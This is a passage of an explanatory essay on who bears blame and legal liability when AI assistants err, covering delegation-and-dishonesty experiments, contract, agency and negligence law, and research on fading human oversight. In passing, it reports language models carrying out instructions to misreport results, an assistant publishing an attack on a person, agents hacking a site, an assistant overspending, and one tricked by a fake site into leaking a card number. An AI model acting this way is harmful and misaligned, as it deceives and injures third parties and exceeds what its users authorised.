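In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called the second of these dangers a "moral crumple zone". A human operator with little control takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the organization behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Others have applied the term to the safety driver in Uber's fatal test-car crash.

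Sparrow anticipated this possibility in the military case. He says that we can insist on holding the officer responsible, but only if we accept that officers will sometimes take full responsibility for actions they had no control over. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes this passage as the classic statement of the argument.

The user of an AI assistant is especially exposed to blame, because the user's name is on the message. Constantinescu makes this point about avatars by comparing their users with airline pilots. When a plane crashes on autopilot, investigators try to find out whether the pilots misread a signal, relied on the autopilot when they shouldn't have, or did nothing wrong. But people are likely to blame the person an avatar represents, without any investigation, when the avatar offends someone.

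The person may even agree with them. Constantinescu cites an experiment by Aymerich-Franch, Kishore and Slater in which participants experienced a robot's body as if it were their own. During a conversation, the robot insulted someone in the participant's voice without the participant's input. The participants felt guilty and wanted to apologize.

A moral crumple zone and a responsibility gap can feel much the same to the user, because in both people blame the user for something the user didn't do. They differ in whether someone further away deserves that blame. If the maker knew that Helen's narrow permission could leak private details and sold the assistant anyway, blaming Helen protects the maker, and Elish's worry applies. If nobody could reasonably have known, nobody deserves the blame, and the right response is to stop looking for someone who does.

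Greg deserves some blame, so he is not simply a scapegoat. But if everyone focuses on his failure to read the screens, nobody may ask why a single tap let the assistant pass on his employees' medical appointments. He would then take the maker's share of the blame as well as his own. In the MJ Rathbun affair, by contrast, the operator was the nearest human but took almost no blame, having stayed anonymous.

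### Vague instructions and dishonesty

The other danger was that people might use an accountability gap to avoid blame, for example by leaving the dishonest part of an instruction unsaid. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments, in four main studies, that tested whether this makes people more willing to cheat.

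In the first two studies, participants in the United States saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Reporting the rolls honestly would earn 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple computer program to report them. In the first study, the researchers assigned each of the 597 participants to report or delegate. In the second, which had 801 participants, those in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The table gives the rounded results, which were very similar in both studies.

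| Who reported the rolls | What participants had to specify | People in first study / second study | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Nothing | 152 / 205 | About 95% |
| A program with explicit rules | The number to report for each possible roll | 142 / 104 | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | One of three sets of examples: honest, partly inflated or all sixes | 150 / 103 | About 50% |
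| A program with a goal | A setting on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 153 / 99 | About 15% |

The second study's numbers for the programs include only people who chose to delegate. Honesty fell even when participants had to write out the false reports as rules, which the researchers had not expected. It fell much further when they could set a goal. The 15% figure uses a somewhat strict standard, since it counts anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy as dishonest. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues looked at the size of the reported rolls instead.

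The third study is closer to everyday use because participants wrote instructions in their own words instead of setting a dial. Each of the 390 participants wrote instructions once for a person and once for a language model. Participants classed about 25% of the instructions as asking for some cheating, while independent raters put the figure at 40%. The study found no clear evidence that people asked a machine to cheat more often than they asked a person. Plain language therefore did not have nearly as large an effect as the dial, perhaps because participants still had to say how to report the rolls.

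People and language models differed in how often they carried out the instructions to cheat. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them more for complying, yet many refused to cheat. A fourth study replaced the dice with a tax on earnings that went to the Red Cross, so that cheating took money from a charity. Across the two tasks, people carried out about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the dice task.

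General reminders about honesty did little to stop most of the models from misreporting rolls in the dice task. The most effective measure was a line at the end of the user's instruction that explicitly forbade misreporting the rolls, but someone would have to write such a line for every kind of task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the compliance rates may not apply to current assistants. There is less reason to think the findings about people are out of date.

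### Does a vague instruction excuse the person who gave it?

Vague instructions were a poor excuse in the dice task, because the only way to raise the profit was to report false numbers. Anyone who turned the dial toward profit could work out what the program would do. When the researchers asked a separate group to predict how a program would behave after training on each set of examples, the most common answers were correct. Participants who chose the dial or the examples avoided explicitly telling the program to lie, but they had a fairly good idea that they were asking it to.

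Most errands are different because they can be done honestly. Someone who writes "Get a good price for my bike" has not asked the assistant to invent a rival buyer. If it does, she can truthfully say that she expected it to bargain honestly, as she would expect a friend to. Nobody can list every lie they don't want told. But if she wrote "Do whatever it takes" because she preferred not to know the details, her ignorance excuses her no more than Greg's excuses him.

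The comparison with a friend also has a weakness. When we give a friend a vague instruction, we rely partly on the friend's conscience, and many people in the experiments refused to cheat. A user may not be able to rely on an assistant in the same way. A first-time user might not know this, but that excuse gets weaker as the risk becomes common knowledge. Krook, who takes the responsibility gap seriously, would make users legally responsible for such risks.

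The operator of MJ Rathbun gave a more troubling kind of vague instruction, "You respond, dont ask me", which gave no guidance on what to write and discouraged the assistant from checking. Even if the operator never wanted an attack on Shambaugh, they made it less likely that they would hear about one in time to stop it. They can fairly be blamed for that, whatever they knew about the post.

Makers influence how easily users can claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret an instruction, and Köbis and colleagues advise against any design that helps users make that claim. They also recommend keeping the option of not delegating, which many people may prefer. After trying both, 74% of participants in the third and fourth studies said they would rather do the task themselves next time. A company deserves part of the blame for the resulting lies if it offers customers a dial marked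 "maximize profit" and knows how they are likely to use it.

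## Who is liable when the assistant gets it wrong?

When no human made the decision, legal liability is easier to assign than moral blame, because it often depends on whose tool caused the loss or what the parties agreed beforehand. The usual legal starting point is that a deal made by an assistant binds its user. The user can then try to recover the loss from the seller, the bank or the assistant's maker, but each claim falls under different rules and often a separate contract.

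### Deals that no person read

Most US states answered the basic question of who is liable long before AI assistants existed. Their rules come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has enacted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. A federal statute, E-SIGN, has a similar rule.

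Section 14 of the model law covers "electronic agents", which are programs that people use to start or answer transactions without reviewing them. Two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A program can also form a contract with a human. The drafters explain in their official comments that the intention a contract normally requires comes from the programming and use of the machine. Section 9 attributes the resulting order or message to the person who used the program.

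The drafters had fairly simple systems in mind, such as a bookseller's website that takes orders and a carmaker's computer that orders parts within preset limits. Someone who tells an assistant to "find something nice for my sister's birthday" has decided much less than the carmaker. But the drafters expected that AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's overview, concludes that if an assistant places an order or clicks "I agree", the user has probably agreed.

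Section 14 removes only one objection to a contract, that no person accepted the offer. Ordinary contract law still decides whether the parties reached a deal and on what terms. If Robb had sold his keyboard in Ohio instead of Toronto, he would have needed another reason to escape the sale, such as an error that the buyer should have noticed, and a low price on a used keyboard would hardly count as one.

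### A tool or an employee?

People often compare AI assistants to human ones, and the law has detailed rules for people who act for others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarizes these rules for American judges, who often follow it. Agency arises when one person (the principal) and another (the agent) agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A program cannot be an agent under this definition because it is not a person and cannot agree to anything. The Restatement's comments class programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" (quoted in Wu, 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*).

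When the agent is human, liability depends largely on the agent's authority. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who tells her assistant at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although two other services cost $100 and $75. He probably had authority to do so, because the boss didn't specify a method, the matter was urgent, and he could reasonably believe that she would accept the expense. Without that reasonable belief, he would have had no actual authority.

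CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes a case where a lot of money could depend on whether an assistant is treated as a tool or an employee. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco startup, told an AI assistant to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford. Andrew Lee, the founder of Tasklet, which makes the assistant, said that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions, and that his company does not yet recommend using assistants for shopping.

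Suppose American law applied and Heyneman had given the job to a human employee who knew what the company could afford. She could hardly have believed that he wanted to spend $30,000, so she would have lacked actual authority. The organizers could still have held him to the deal if he had given them reason to think she could agree to a fee. Otherwise they could have sued her, because a person who wrongly claims authority is usually liable for the loss. If Heyneman had to pay, he could have tried to recover the money from her.

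With an AI assistant, no employee can bear any of this. If the assistant is only Heyneman's tool, the organizers can claim the whole fee from him, and he has to try to recover it from Tasklet. A court might soften this result by borrowing the rules on authority, since the Uniform Act leaves the rest of contract law in place, but a user can't count on that.

The assistant's maker could conceivably be the user's legal agent, because a company is a person in law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant proceed on a similar theory, that a vendor of hiring software was the employer's agent and liable for discrimination. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper, concludes that if anyone is to be the user's agent, it has to be the service provider, with full responsibility for what the assistant does.

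However, a legal agent must normally put the principal's interests first, and makers have interests of their own. They write instructions that override the user's, sometimes for good safety reasons, and they may earn money from the shops an assistant recommends. Desai and Riedl find that computer scientists have largely neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest in their work on AI behavior, and argue that they should design systems to account for both. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) summarized a draft bill that would require assistants to act "with a duty of loyalty to their user". Warner introduced the bill, the AI AGENT Act, on July 21 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

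### Harm to people outside the deal

An assistant can also harm people without making a contract. Companies facing claims for such harm have argued that the AI was responsible. The best-known attempt failed in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could book a normal ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not grant the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the claim and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

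The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

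The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few would find the airline's argument more persuasive. It is less clear how far the reasoning extends to private users. Moffatt won by showing negligent misrepresentation, which meant proving that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that he reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. A large airline owes its customers a duty of care, but Robb's buyer would have to show that Robb, a private seller, owed one too and was careless in letting Muse reply for him.

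California now bars Air Canada's defense by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers an assistant's owner as well as its maker. The injured person still has to prove the case, and a defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that others share the fault.

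This leaves ordinary negligence law. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports the usual requirements from a discussion among lawyers in Washington: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, and a legally recognized injury caused by that failure. If Daniel sued over his leaked cancer appointment, Helen would have a good defense because she had relied on an explicit assurance, but Greg would have a poor one. Daniel could also sue the maker for careless testing, or for a defective product if the court accepted that an assistant is a product. American courts have begun to accept this for AI. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward, as Dickinson Wright notes.

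Negligence law therefore holds roughly the same people liable as tracing held morally responsible, and sometimes it holds nobody liable. If Helen and the maker were both careful, Daniel may have to bear his own loss.

### Two tickets to the wrong Portland

Most mistakes will be smaller and involve a payment. Suppose Owen, who lives in Oregon, tells his assistant to buy two tickets to a band's concert in Portland. The assistant buys nonrefundable tickets, $340 in all, to the band's concert in Portland, Maine. The seller described the concert correctly and charged the advertised price.

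Owen's first idea is to cancel. Under Section 10 of the Uniform Act, a shopper who types 20 instead of 2 on a website that gives her no chance to check the order can cancel it if she tells the seller promptly, follows reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and has not benefited from them. But this right covers only a human's own mistake when dealing with someone else's program. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws left errors made by a program to the general law of mistake, so the act protects a person who deals with someone else's assistant better than a person who uses one.

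Under the law of mistake, when only the buyer was mistaken, he can usually cancel only if the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. He also must not have accepted the risk of the mistake. An Oregon billing address gives a ticket seller little reason to suspect a mistake, because fans travel. The seller could also argue that Owen accepted the risk when he let software choose. So Owen probably can't cancel the purchase, though he may be able to resell the tickets.

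His next idea is to dispute the payment. Regulation E, the federal rule for debit cards and electronic bank transfers, limits what consumers lose when someone takes money from their account without authority. But if the consumer gave that person the card, code or other means of access, the bank can treat the person's transfers as authorized until the consumer tells it otherwise. This applies even if the person exceeds the consumer's instructions, such as a relative who borrows a card for groceries and buys a television.

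Regulation E refers to a "person", which an assistant is not, but this probably doesn't help Owen. If the assistant is his tool, he made the payment himself. If the company that runs the assistant counts as the person who made it, he gave that company access. Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, also protects only against use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, told Kiplinger, "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility." Painter has a commercial interest in the problem, but his description fits the regulations.

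Small changes to the facts would give Owen a better case:

| What went wrong | Does the sale bind Owen? | Can he dispute the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant chose the wrong Portland | Probably | Probably not |
| The assistant ordered 200 tickets instead of two | Perhaps not, because the seller had reason to notice | Probably not as an unauthorized payment, but he can ask the seller to undo the sale |
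| The seller sent tickets for a different band | Yes, but the seller broke the agreement | Yes, with a credit card; with a debit card it depends mainly on the card network's rules |
| A fake ticket site tricked the assistant into entering the card number, and thieves used it | There was no real sale | Probably, because he never meant to give the thieves access |

### What the bank and the maker put in their contracts

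The bank's terms may also mention assistants. The Blaze (2026) reported that Wells Fargo and Citi hold customers responsible for mistakes by an assistant they have allowed into their accounts. For Owen, such a clause would mostly confirm what Regulation E already implies. It could not take away his protection against thieves, because the federal statute behind the regulation does not let consumers sign away their rights.

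It may be harder to determine whether the customer gave the assistant access at all. In late October, according to The Blaze, banks had detected signs of AI assistants in customers' accounts. Many appeared to be using valid logins that customers had given them, but others seemed to have entered without permission. When the password is correct, a bank may struggle to tell these cases apart, and so may a customer who has connected several assistants and forgotten one.

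American Express offers more than the regulations require. According to CBS News, it announced that it would protect eligible cardholders from "charges related to AI agent error" when they use certain assistants, whose identity it verifies at the time of purchase. Kiplinger describes it as the only credit card provider with such cover so far. Because the promise is voluntary, American Express can define its limits, and people could disagree about what counts as an "error". Choosing the wrong Portland looks like an error by the assistant. The Davos booking is less clear, because American Express might argue that the assistant did what Heyneman asked and that he forgot to mention a budget.

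Finally, Owen could turn to the assistant's maker, but the maker wrote the contract between them. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Consumer terms are separate, and in many places consumer law limits what a company can exclude. But *Agents Aren’t Agents* lists clauses that service providers often use against users: private arbitration instead of court, a ban on joining other customers in a class action, and a cap on damages. The cap hardly matters for $340, but the ban on class actions matters more because few people will bring a case alone for that amount.

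A contract between the maker and the user does not bind outsiders. Daniel never accepted the maker's terms, so a "solely responsible" clause in Helen's contract would not stop him from suing the maker. The clause might still let the maker demand that Helen reimburse it for what it had to pay him.

### The European Union

European law gives injured people a more direct claim against the maker, but only for certain kinds of harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software as a product, even when it runs on the maker's servers. Mackey's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* compares a defective AI system under these rules to a defective microwave oven. The maker is liable even if it was not careless, as long as the injured person proves that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If the technology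 makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume part of the case.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people do not use for work. If an assistant wrongly deleted a user's only copies of ten years of family photos, the user might have a claim. If Owen lived in Lyon and the assistant had sent him to the wrong city, he would not have a claim, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses. It also would not cover Daniel's loss of privacy by itself.

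A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, after industry groups objected to the burden on developers. People harmed by an assistant that works as designed must therefore rely on each country's contract and negligence law, or on specific laws such as the EU's privacy rules. Mackey regards harm caused by a non-defective system acting independently as the main gap in the European approach.

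The EU's AI Act is mostly about preventing harm and does not decide who pays for it. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for information and using one's own judgment.

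Article 14 does not normally apply to consumer assistants, because the act reserves the high-risk category for certain regulated products and for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and access to education. Booking dinner and answering email are not listed. An assistant could come closer to the category if, for example, Greg told his to rank job applicants. The duties do not yet apply even to high-risk systems. Under a July 2026 amendment, they begin on December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

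### When an assistant enters a computer without permission

Treating the assistant as the user's tool can help or harm the user under American hacking law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. Amazon used it to sue Perplexity, whose browser assistant shops on Amazon for its users. In March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off the site because Amazon had withdrawn its permission. In August an appeals court lifted the order. It held that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity probably does not access them.

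The appeals court relied on the fact that this assistant works through the browser on the user's own computer. It left open what would happen if a company controlled an assistant from its own servers, as Meta does with Muse. Wu proposes that, wherever the software runs, courts should presume that its maker shares the user's permission to enter a site, unless the maker used the visit for its own purposes.

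The ruling was a problem only for Amazon, because its customers were allowed on the site. But if an assistant entered a system that its user had no right to enter, the same reasoning would suggest that the user had broken in. The user could probably avoid conviction because they had not intended to break in. The assistant has no intentions in the legal sense, and its maker may not have known about the task, so it may be hard to prosecute anyone for the break-in.

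A bill announced on October 1, 2026, would change this. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the AI Agent Accountability Act covers two groups:

- **Operators** would be liable if they knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- **Developers** would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards.

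The US and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group. The bill's sponsors, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, announced it after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

The meaning of recklessness is unclear here, because a program cannot consciously disregard a risk. Hawley's own description makes more sense. In an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". That might have covered MJ Rathbun's operator if the assistant had broken into matplotlib's servers instead of writing a blog post. It would not cover Owen or Heyneman, because the bill is about hacking and neither of their assistants hacked anything.

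The bill had not become law when Dickinson Wright reviewed it on November 9. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so the bill's prospects are uncertain. No federal statute yet covers liability for AI assistants in general.

### Paying without explaining

At a Senate hearing the day before the bill was announced, Hawley said developers should pay for the harm their products cause. Chris Painter, who heads METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked companies and the government to tell the public more about incidents and safeguards. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that several senators supported him. A company could pay for the harm it causes without disclosing more about its incidents and safeguards.

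Air Canada gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used and did not explain why customers should have trusted the other web page more. The tribunal still ordered it to pay. In Bovens's terms, there was a judgment and a consequence but very little explanation. Moffatt got most of the money back without learning why the chatbot had given the wrong answer. The only sign that the next passenger might get a better answer was an employee's email promising to update the chatbot.

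Arrangements that compensate victims more easily may require even less explanation of what went wrong. If American Express refunds Owen's $340, neither he nor the assistant's maker has much reason to find out why it picked Maine. Mackey favors compulsory insurance or a compensation fund for high-risk AI systems, which could pay victims without proof of fault. He expects insurers to charge more for systems that seem dangerous, so they would at least collect information about failures. But insurers need to know how often an assistant fails and what the failures cost, and they don't have to tell the person who received a false message why it was sent.

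When a loss is large, a lawsuit may be the best way to learn what happened, because it can force companies to hand over records. It is little help when the loss is small or isn't one a court would recognize. Robb's buyer lost only an evening and some fuel, and a rule about who pays for the fuel would not have given him an explanation.

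## Why do people stop checking an assistant that usually works?

Checking at the right moment would have prevented many of the losses described so far. Robb would have stopped the sale if he had been reading the chat with his buyer, and Owen would have noticed "Maine" if he had looked at the order page. But people tend to check an assistant less the longer it works well. Psychologists were testing explanations for this habit decades before AI assistants existed.

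### How checking fades

Suppose Tom owns a building with ten apartments. His assistant writes to the tenants, schedules repairs and pays contractors, and it asks him to approve each payment. In the first week he opens every invoice and compares it with the quote. Every invoice matches its quote, so he begins to expect the next one to match too.

The prompts arrive while Tom is working at his day job, so his attention goes to the work that nobody else is handling. Without ever deciding to be careless, he checks less often and then less closely. He opens only the large invoices, then reads only the name and the amount, and by the fourth month he approves payments from his lock screen while walking to the train. That month a scammer emails an invoice in the name of Tom's plumber, with a new bank account number. The prompt reads "Pay $640 to Hartley Plumbing?", just as it did for the last genuine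 bill, and Tom taps "Approve".

Checking less also makes the assistant seem more reliable, because Tom discovers errors only when he looks for them. If it overpaid an electrician by $15 in the second month and he never opened the invoice, he remembers that payment as a success.

He can learn less about rare failures than he might think, even from a truly clean record. An assistant that gets one payment in 1,000 wrong will handle 200 payments without a mistake about 82% of the time. One that is ten times as error-prone will still do so about 13% of the time. Those 200 payments also didn't test how the assistant handles a forged invoice.

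### Three ways to miss the same mistake

Tom's failure is automation complacency if he stops opening invoices that he ought to open, because the assistant has been right so often.

Tom shows automation bias if he follows the assistant's output instead of his own judgment. He may be paying close attention when he does this. For example, he opens the forged invoice and sees an unfamiliar account number, but approves the payment because the assistant has added the note "matches earlier invoices". Psychologists call this an error of commission because he acts on wrong advice. He would make an error of omission if the assistant's summary of his morning email left out a tenant's report of smelling gas, and he therefore assumed that nothing was urgent.

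Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to permission prompts as their number grows, and it does not require trust in the assistant. Even if Tom distrusted his assistant, he would probably read the last ten of 60 daily prompts less carefully than the first. The psychologist Bainbridge similarly warned that too many flashing red alarm lights in a control room confuse the operator.

These failures need different remedies. Fewer prompts would reduce Tom's fatigue, but he would also see less of the assistant's work and might become more complacent. A list of its past mistakes might make him less complacent without helping him read the sixtieth prompt. But in real cases the two failures are hard to separate. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central.

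### The operator who has nothing to do

The classic account of the problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), draws its examples from process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge wrote that engineers who considered human operators unreliable had tried to replace them with automation, but left them the tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks were usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

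People are bad at watching something on which very little happens. Experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot do it effectively for more than about half an hour. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary that draws on psychology and neuroscience, concludes that perfect vigilance is impossible. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and Bainbridge expected operators to monitor a system poorly if it had worked acceptably for a long time.

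Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are". A permission prompt has the same weakness, because the assistant's log will record Tom's tap as an approval whether or not he read anything.

Bainbridge considered another irony more serious. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. She called this "an impossible task" because the operator cannot keep up with the computer's decisions and can only judge in a general way whether they look acceptable.

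That is too pessimistic for much of what an assistant does. Tom can judge a plumbing bill and delegates it only to save time. Her point applies better when he asks the assistant to compare 60 insurance policies and choose one. He can confirm that the chosen policy exists and covers the building, but he would have to repeat the whole comparison to find out whether it was the best of the 60.

Bainbridge also explained why it is hard to step in suddenly. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over an automated plant quickly doesn't have that knowledge. Tom is in a similar position when the prompt "Move the electrician to Tuesday?" interrupts his dinner. He hasn't read any of the six messages about who will be home on Tuesday that the assistant's model has just processed.

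She thinks it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often to keep the operator alert, because he would stop trusting it. Checking can even do harm. In a study she cites, people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made all the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work.

### Twenty minutes in a flight simulator

Bainbridge argued mostly from other people's studies and her knowledge of industry. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. They had 40 people operate a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while a program monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The program sometimes missed a malfunction,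 which the participants were supposed to catch.

The experiment varied the share of malfunctions that the program detected. For some participants this share stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant program were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than participants with a variable one.

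A good record probably does not fully explain why people stop checking, since the constant programs included a poor one. A steady pattern may be enough, perhaps because nothing happens to make people reconsider how closely they are watching. Parasuraman and Riley's later review of how people use and misuse automation also lists consistency, along with reliability and workload, among the factors that affect monitoring.

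When participants had only to watch the systems, they caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the program was. So they could see the failures, but missed them when they had other things to do. This doesn't contradict Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because each session lasted only half an hour. But the finding is awkward for AI assistants, since people delegate errands so that they can do something else.

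We can't infer from the experiment how large the effect would be for Tom, because its participants watched a simulated aircraft for two hours in all, while he reads short messages over several months. But it does show that the effect can appear within a single session and that competing tasks are a major factor.

Researchers have offered at least two explanations of what happens to attention in such cases. Parasuraman and his colleagues think people shift attention from the automated task to their other tasks. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose instead that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when there is less work to do. If so, someone with nothing to do except watch should perform badly, but the participants in the simulator did not. Shrinking capacity may still explain the boredom of someone who watches an assistant all afternoon, but most users never watch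 for that long.

Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence in their review that experience or a good warning overcomes the problem. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias also affects both groups, in teams as well as individually, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. So a line in an app that says "Please review carefully" will probably do little, and Tom can't safely assume that his wife will catch what he misses.

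These findings are about groups, and Parasuraman and Riley note that large individual differences make it hard to predict how any one person will use automation. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Recruiters with a better AI and a worse one

If people save effort when they trust a machine, they should work less with a better one. Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 résumés and chose whom to interview for a software job, judging only by mathematical ability. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested people's math skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. The recruiters received their normal hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

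He assigned the recruiters at random to work alone or with one of three AI tools, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. They judged the first 12 résumés for practice and learned after each one whether they had been right. The table gives approximate results for the other 32, adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

| AI tool | Advice followed | Time per résumé | Correct decisions |
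|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.5% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.5% |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters adjusted their effort to the tool. Those with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer on each résumé than the others did. Those with the 85% tool took about as long as recruiters who worked alone, which suggests that the worse tool made people work harder rather than the better one making them lazy.

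The evidence is weaker for Dell'Acqua's conclusion that the better tool led to worse decisions. The difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point scale that also took account of the recruiters' confidence, the group with the worse tool scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, which applies the study to AI that manages inboxes and completes whole tasks, overstates the results by calling them "clear and striking".

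Recruiters with the better tool rejected its advice about a quarter of the time, although Big Think writes that they "blindly followed" it. If they had followed all of its advice, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of about 74.5%. The published figures imply that roughly seven in ten of their rejections were wrong.

In the paper's mathematical model, a worker can either accept the machine's answer or make the effort to get the right answer herself. She makes the effort only when the machine's chance of being wrong is high enough to justify it. Suppose that threshold is 10%. If the machine has an 85% chance of being right, she checks its answer and no errors get through. If it has a 95% chance, she doesn't check, and 5% of the answers are wrong. The more accurate machine leads to more errors, even though her choice is sensible in both cases.

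In the model, effort always produces the right answer, but the recruiters who worked alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Still, the model shows that people may check less even when they are neither lazy nor misled about how good the machine is.

### When is a check worth making?

A similar calculation works for an assistant's prompts, and it can allow for checks that fail. It needs four quantities:

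- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that a check would catch the error.
- *L* is the loss if the error goes through.
- *c* is the cost of the check.

A check pays when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*.

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, so *p* is 0.001. Reading a prompt properly takes Tom 20 seconds and catches half of all errors, so *d* is 0.5. If a wrong payment would mean 30 minutes on the phone, or 1,800 seconds, the check saves him an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × 1,800 = 0.9 seconds, which isn't worth 20 seconds of reading. But if the error would take up 100 hours in work and worry, the same check saves an average of 180 seconds, nine times as long as it takes. The check saves as much time as it takes when the loss is about 11 hours.

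Now suppose Tom receives 200 prompts, and an error in one would lose him 100 hours, while an error in any other would lose him 30 minutes. Reading them all takes 67 minutes and saves about six on average, so he would do better to read none. It would be best to read only the dangerous one, but he can't if he has to read it to tell it apart from the other 199. Here, reading everything saves time overall only if more than about 11% of the prompts are dangerous.

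So Tom's habit may be sensible and still lose him a lot of money one day. It also makes the checks he does make less thorough. A glance at the name and amount takes two seconds instead of 20, but it can't reveal a changed account number, so for that error *d* is zero and the two seconds are wasted.

The chance of an error also varies between prompts. If one in 20 invoices with a new account number is fraudulent, *p* is 0.05 for those invoices, and a 20-second check saves 45 seconds on average, even when the loss is only 30 minutes. Tom has learned from experience the average chance of an error across all invoices, which is the wrong figure to use here.

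### When other people bear the loss

Tom will naturally consider how an error would affect him. Suppose his assistant tells all ten tenants that a plumber needs to get into their apartments on Thursday, when the appointment is on Friday. Each tenant takes a day off work for nothing, while Tom spends ten minutes apologizing.

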